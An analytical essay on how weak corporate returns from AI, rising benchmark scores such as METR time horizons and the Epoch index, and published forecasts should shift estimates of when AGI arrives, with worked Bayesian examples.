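The effect on when AGI arrives could be large. If AGI needs training runs *F* times as big as today's, and developers make runs *g* times bigger each year, the wait is log(*F*)/log(*g*) years. If *F* were 1,000, a value chosen only for illustration, the wait would be five years at Patel's figure of fourfold growth a year. If tighter funding cut growth to twofold, it would be ten. If spending stopped growing and developers gained only from chips that offered 40% more computing per dollar each year, it would be about 20. Better methods would shorten all of these waits by letting researchers do more with the same chips. Nobody knows the real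 value of *F*, or whether bigger runs are enough.

Even failed pilots bring in money for a while, since a bank that drops a trial after a year has still paid for that year. But that income is less secure than income from satisfied customers, and a year of poor returns could lead to cancelled contracts a year or two later.

### Whether investment had fallen by late 2026

Investment had not fallen, even though McKinsey's respondents were no more likely than a year earlier to see AI affecting profit. After the $725 billion count, Amazon raised its spending plan for the year to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, July 2026), and Alphabet raised its own to between $195 billion and $205 billion. If weak returns were going to cut off funding quickly, the cuts should have begun by then.

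Part of the explanation is that the laboratories' own revenue rose steeply in 2026, according to press reports of their run rates, so investors had more encouraging figures to look at than the profits of the laboratories' customers. The four large companies may also believe that they would lose more by having too few data centres than by having too many. Both reasons could hold even if AI was not paying off for most of the firms that used it.

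Some investors were unhappy. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE ran the headline *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*. A falling share price makes it harder for managers to defend the next increase. The totals don't rule out that spending would have grown even faster if more customers had been able to show a return.

Spending figures also lag behind changes in managers' confidence. Companies order chips and start buildings long before the computers are running, and most of the money for 2026 was committed or planned before the year's results were known. If managers had lost confidence that autumn, the four companies would still have reported record spending for 2026, and researchers would not have run short of computing power until 2027 or 2028.

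## How far slow adoption should move an AGI forecast

Weak returns from AI are more likely if AGI is far away than if it is close, so learning about them should push a forecast later. How far depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing weak returns if AGI is far away divided by the probability of seeing them if it is close.

### An illustrative calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented. In early 2025 a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within five years. She then learns that most companies are earning little from AI. She thinks such weak returns were 80% likely if AGI was coming within five years, and 90% likely if it was coming later or never.

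Picture 1,000 possible worlds. AGI comes early in 300 of them, and 240 of those have weak returns. It comes late or never in the other 700, and 630 of those have weak returns. The forecaster now knows she is in one of the 870 worlds with weak returns, and AGI comes early in 240 of them, or 28%. As a formula:

P(early | weak) = P(early) × P(weak | early) / (P(early) × P(weak | early) + P(late) × P(weak | late))

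A colleague also starts at 30% but thinks weak returns had only a 40% chance if AGI was coming early. That leaves 120 early worlds and 630 late ones, so his forecast falls to 16%.

Two forecasters who have read the same news can differ about deployment lag. One expects large companies to take years to get much out of any new technology. She may also expect AI to improve fastest inside the labs, so that the tools on sale stay clumsy until shortly before AGI. She would then expect roughly the weak returns seen in 2025 even if AGI were five years away. The other forecaster expects companies to adopt anything useful within months and AI abilities to arrive gradually. On his view, systems five years short of AGI should already be doing large parts of people's jobs, and the savings should be visible in company accounts.

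If returns had been strong, her forecast would have risen to 46% and his to 72%. Anyone who would have treated strong returns as a sign that AGI was approaching therefore can't dismiss weak returns as irrelevant.

The starting forecast matters as well:

| Chance of early AGI before the news | After, if weak returns were 80% likely with early AGI | After, if they were 40% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% |
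| 30% | 28% | 16% |
| 60% | 57% | 40% |

### Allowing for a poor study

In the example, weak returns are an established fact. But in August 2025 people learned only that a report had found weak returns, and that report could have been wrong.

Suppose a study like NANDA's had a 95% chance of producing a headline about mass failure if returns were weak, and a 70% chance if they were strong, because its test of success leaves out modest gains. The colleague's chance of seeing that headline would then be 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 80%, if AGI is coming early, and 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 92.5%, if it is coming late. Seeing it lowers his forecast from 30% to 27%, rather than to 16%. The MIT figure alone therefore gave even someone who believed that firms quickly adopt whatever works little reason to change his forecast.

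Better surveys have since confirmed that returns were weak for most firms, which justifies a larger change. But he should make that change only once, because the MIT report, Slok's chart and McKinsey's survey are all largely signs of the same fact, that companies were not yet getting much out of AI. If he treated them as independent, each with the 40% and 90% probabilities, his forecast would drop to about 4%.

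The same observation also becomes stronger evidence as the forecast date approaches. Weak returns in 2025 hardly conflict with AGI in 2030. By 2029, the first forecaster might give weak returns a 30% chance if AGI was a year away and an 85% chance if it wasn't. If she had learned nothing else, her forecast would fall from 28% to 12%.

### What people had predicted beforehand

Two well-known forecasters had this kind of disagreement around January 2025, in the comments on "AI Timelines", a 2023 discussion on the website LessWrong. The missing product was a consumer personal assistant, but the reasoning applies equally to business tools.

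Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had expected AI agents that could book flights, reserve restaurant tables and do simple shopping to go on sale at about the time AI could do half-hour programming tasks. By the end of 2024, AI could do programming tasks that took people several hours, but there was still no assistant she wanted to use.

Cotra wrote to Daniel Kokotajlo that if working AI personal assistants had appeared in 2024, they would both have moved their forecasts at least slightly earlier, so the lack of assistants had to count a little in the other direction. How much it counted depended on how strongly a person had believed that superintelligence by 2027 required personal assistants by 2024. Cotra thought that many people strongly believed this, that Kokotajlo hardly believed it at all, and that she was somewhere in between.

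Kokotajlo accepted this. He pointed out that in a scenario he wrote in 2021, useful assistants appear only at the start of 2026, a year or two before superintelligence. Their absence in 2024 was therefore very weak evidence against his forecast. This is a good defence because he had published the prediction years earlier, and it would be much weaker if he had decided only afterwards that assistants were unnecessary. By the same standard, it would have counted heavily against his scenario if assistants had still been missing well after the start of 2026.

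Cotra's forecast moved earlier overall, because AI agents were improving at tasks that take a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected, and this outweighed the missing assistant. She wrote that her timeline would have been as short as Kokotajlo's if she had got the assistant too.

The same check applies to company pilots. A sceptic who wrote in 2023 that AGI by 2030 would require visible profits from AI at most large firms by 2025 could reasonably make AGI by 2030 much less probable in their forecast when those profits didn't appear. Someone who first thought of this requirement after reading the MIT headline has much less reason to do so.

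### Capability and returns between 2025 and 2026

The following year provides a rough test of how closely business returns track what AI can do.

One measure of AI capability is the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the time a human expert needs for a task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on more than a hundred such tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

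In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about three and a half hours (214 minutes). METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. That is more than four times GPT-5's horizon, about seven months after GPT-5's release.

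Both numbers are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are not hard enough. In March, it also corrected a mistake that had inflated recent results by up to 20%. Still, even the bottom of the Mythos interval is more than twice GPT-5's score.

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of test. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, much as an IQ test does, and gives more weight to those that best separate strong models from weak ones. Scores are meaningful only in comparison, so Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. In September 2026 it scored GPT-6 Astra at 167. That is a gain of 17 points in the 13 months after GPT-5, nearly as much as the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

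When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship still holds, 17 points are about 3.4 doublings, or a horizon about ten times as long.

Meanwhile, the share of McKinsey's respondents who said AI had raised or lowered their firm's profits went from 39% in its survey of June and July 2025 to 37% in its survey of May and June 2026. GPT-6 Astra came too late to affect either survey. The best model available during the first was OpenAI's o3-pro, at 147.5 in Epoch AI's table. During the second it was GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7, until Claude Fable 5 narrowly passed it in June 2026. A gain of about 14 points had therefore produced no visible change in how many firms reported an effect on profits.

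If profits followed model improvements by a fixed year, the 2026 survey would reflect the models of 2025. The best score rose by more than 17 points between June 2024 and June 2025, so the share should still have gone up. The flat result fits better with a delay that varies a lot between firms, or with a threshold, where tools earn little until they are reliable enough to do a long task without help.

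The share of firms reporting a profit effect changed little over this period, even as measured AI capability rose. It would probably have been just as flat if AI had stopped improving, so a forecaster can't use it to tell whether AI improved. This is limited evidence from one year of one survey, and other business figures did respond. The Census adoption rate rose, and AI developers' reported revenue multiplied. The weakness is specific to figures like the profit measure, which sceptics relied on most in 2025.

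### Do the tests overstate what AI can do?

Returns may instead have been flat because useful ability barely improved, and benchmark scores may have risen because developers got better at passing the tests.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular tests, which makes some models look better than they are. Second Thoughts quotes an early example of a misleading score from Narayanan and Kapoor. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards knowledge of the law, which language models are good at, and largely leaves out the practical skills a lawyer needs.

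METR acknowledges this problem too. The people it times are skilled but new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a new freelancer eight hours, and a colleague who knows the project might need far less time. As is usual for benchmarks, the tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when reviewers judged the work as a whole.

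*Claude Fable 5, or Mythos for the masses* describes a benchmark called FrontierCode, in which more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects helped to test whether a project would accept code written by AI. The code had to work, match the project's standards, come with useful tests and leave unrelated parts alone. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the main set of 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest ones. Cognition, the company behind FrontierCode, sells a programming agent, but it gains little from publishing low scores.

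Whether the tests increasingly overstate AI's ability matters more than how much they overstate it. Redwood Research, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI's time horizon on tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap is not growing quickly. On software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources, it estimates that the horizon is around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, rather than the roughly four times it had expected. The horizon is longer because an AI can write its own tests and keep revising until it passes them.

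If a test overstates the horizon by a constant factor *k* and the horizon doubles every *d* months, AI reaches a given horizon on real work *d* × log₂(*k*) months after reaching it on the test. The April 2026 forecast update by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At four months, a threefold overstatement means a delay of just over six months. A hundredfold overstatement, which might be realistic for work far from software, means about 27 months. These delays are short because the assumed growth is fast, and nobody knows whether it will last. If *k* grew as quickly as the measured horizon, practical ability would not be improving.

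The two readings predict different results:

| Evidence | If the gains are real and firms are slow | If the tests mostly overstate the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI code that maintainers would accept, across new models | Rises with the capability index | Stays flat while the index rises |
| Time horizon on companies' own tasks | A steady fraction of METR's figure | A shrinking fraction |
| New firms built around AI | Clearly more profitable than old rivals | About as profitable as old rivals |

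The first row would be the most useful, provided the maintainers judged the work without knowing which model wrote it and the tasks were new to every model. Redwood's estimate is evidence against the second column for software. The question is much more open for law, accounting or procurement.

### What forecasters did

Forecasters moved in different directions over the same months, and they were forecasting different things.

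Metaculus, a website where the public makes predictions, has a question on when "weakly general AI" will arrive. To qualify, a single system must pass a kind of Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It does not have to be able to do a job. The median forecast was April 2027 as of August 2025, November 2027 as of November 2025, and August 2028 as of July 2026. A question with harder criteria, which also include tasks like assembling a model car, had a median of October 2032 as of July 2026.

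Part of the slippage can be explained without any bad news. If someone thinks an event is equally likely every month, their median date stays the same distance ahead, so it moves back a month for every month in which nothing happens. The Metaculus median moved back 16 months over about 11 months, so the wait lengthened by only about five. Four of those five months came between August and November 2025, when the MIT figure and Slok's chart were circulating, but people were also reacting to GPT-5 then. The median combines about 1,800 people's forecasts without a shared explanation, so we can't tell from the timing what changed their minds. Forecasters may also have come to doubt that anyone would train one system to meet all four conditions.

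In April 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates earlier. Its forecasts centre on an "automated coder", an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading AI developer. That milestone does not require other companies to use AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, which is evidence about capability rather than adoption.

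The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much more demanding definition, an AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) in 2047. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050, and an even chance only some years later. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

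Neither a panel's median nor the Metaculus figure shows how much the forecasters thought about company pilots. Individual forecasters who explain their reasoning are more informative.

A forecast that moved later in the same season as the MIT story did not necessarily move because of it. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), written after GPT-5's release, roughly halves an earlier estimate of the probability that AI research will be fully automated within three years. But its argument extrapolates time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, and it puts AI that can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability about four years away.

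Cotra's next revision also concerned capability. On 14 January 2026 she published predictions for the year. Within weeks Cotra, by then at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her software engineering predictions already looked much too conservative.

Some people used commercial evidence when forecasting AGI. Patel argued from weak adoption, Erdil argued from revenue, and Cotra gave a little weight to a consumer product that had not appeared. We can only guess whether corporate adoption affected the group medians.

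### Forecasting AGI and its use separately

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, avoids much of the confusion by forecasting AGI and its adoption separately. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He calls the time from AGI's arrival until AI does half of those jobs the "diffusion gap", and gives it a 25% chance of being under three years and a 50% chance of being under ten.

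He uses revenue to forecast how quickly AI will spread, but hardly at all to forecast when AGI will exist. He bases his AGI forecast on METR's time horizons and on his impression that AI is getting better at understanding its situation. His reasons for later dates include a shortage of computing power around 2028 and the possibility that AI needs continual learning. He bases his forecast of the gap on the history of personal computers, which took about 20 years to go from invaluable in most jobs to used in most jobs, and on AI companies' revenue, which has grown faster than PC companies' did at the same stage. Regulation accounts for nearly all of his probability of a gap longer than ten years.

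Comments on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, show how easily a forecast of when AGI will arrive can be confused with a forecast of when it will replace workers. One reader argued that if AGI arrived by 2027, employment in knowledge work should be collapsing by the end of that year, and offered a bet at odds based on Alexander's 25% estimate. Another replied that AI would replace half of those jobs by 2030 only if AGI came by 2027 and the gap between its arrival and those job losses was under three years. If AGI has a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, and the gap then has a 25% chance of being that short, the chance of both is about 6%.

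That multiplication assumes that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, but it might. If AGI came early because AI had sped up its own development, the AI might be good enough to manage its own introduction into companies, and the gap would be short. An early arrival could also make the gap long, because regulators and managers might be less prepared for AGI in 2027 than in 2040.

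Alexander also gives a median estimate of about four years from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human experts. That is shorter than his median diffusion gap, so in most of his scenarios superhuman AI exists while people still do most knowledge work. On this view, business statistics would look fairly ordinary until very late, and the probability of weak returns if AGI comes early would be closer to 80% than to 40%.

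### Which indicators reveal the most

An indicator is useful for forecasting when AGI will arrive if it would differ clearly depending on how close AI was to doing whole jobs. One way to judge this is to ask how the indicator would change if a much better model came out next month.

| Indicator, from least to most informative | Effect of a much better model |
|---|---|
| Surveys of pilots and returns | Little for a year or more |
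| Adoption rates | Some new users, but no change for firms that already count as users |
| AI developers' revenue | Probably a rise within months |
| Controlled tests on whole jobs | A higher score as soon as somebody runs the test |

Pilot surveys should get the least weight because procedures, budgets, old models and the definition of success can each lead to a pilot being counted as a failure. The surveys are still worth reading for the reasons buyers give. A thousand complaints that tools repeat mistakes after being corrected would be more informative than the percentage of pilots that failed.

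Adoption rates have much larger samples, but they reflect access and habit more than what AI can do. In the Astral Codex Ten comments, a technical lead said a week of programming work now took a one-hour planning meeting and two hours of supervised AI work. A state employee replied that nothing in his job had changed in 18 months, and someone at an organisation close to the public sector said its computers blocked ordinary chatbots. These are anecdotes, but all three people could have bought the same models.

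Revenue is good evidence that customers find a tool useful, because they can cancel it if it disappoints them. It is weaker evidence about AGI, since a developer can earn a fortune from AI that does only a few valuable jobs. Price cuts and long contracts also distort revenue.

Controlled tests on whole jobs would be the best evidence, because only the model changes. Existing tests only partly meet this standard. Agents' Last Exam, described in *AI #172*, was built with the help of more than 300 experts and takes its tasks from real projects that experts had completed in 55 non-physical occupations. But every task needs an answer that can be marked objectively, which excludes much office work, and finishing one project is different from holding a job. Three models with similar results also cost about $1.33, $3.80 and $15.70 per task, so a company might reasonably reject one and buy another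 that is similarly capable.

A test of a whole job would also have to last long enough to measure learning. An accounts department could give an AI system and a newly hired clerk the same work for three months, with the same records and the same manager correcting both. If the clerk needed 20 corrections in the first week and four in the last, while the AI went from ten to nine, the AI would look better in a short trial but still lack the ability to learn on the job, which Patel considers most important. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a smaller test of this kind, a benchmark in which models play a complex board game repeatedly. The results suggest that AI still struggles to learn from experience.

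One such trial would show what the AI still lacks. To estimate how long closing that gap will take, the department would have to repeat the trial with each new generation of models and track how quickly the AI's learning approached the clerk's.
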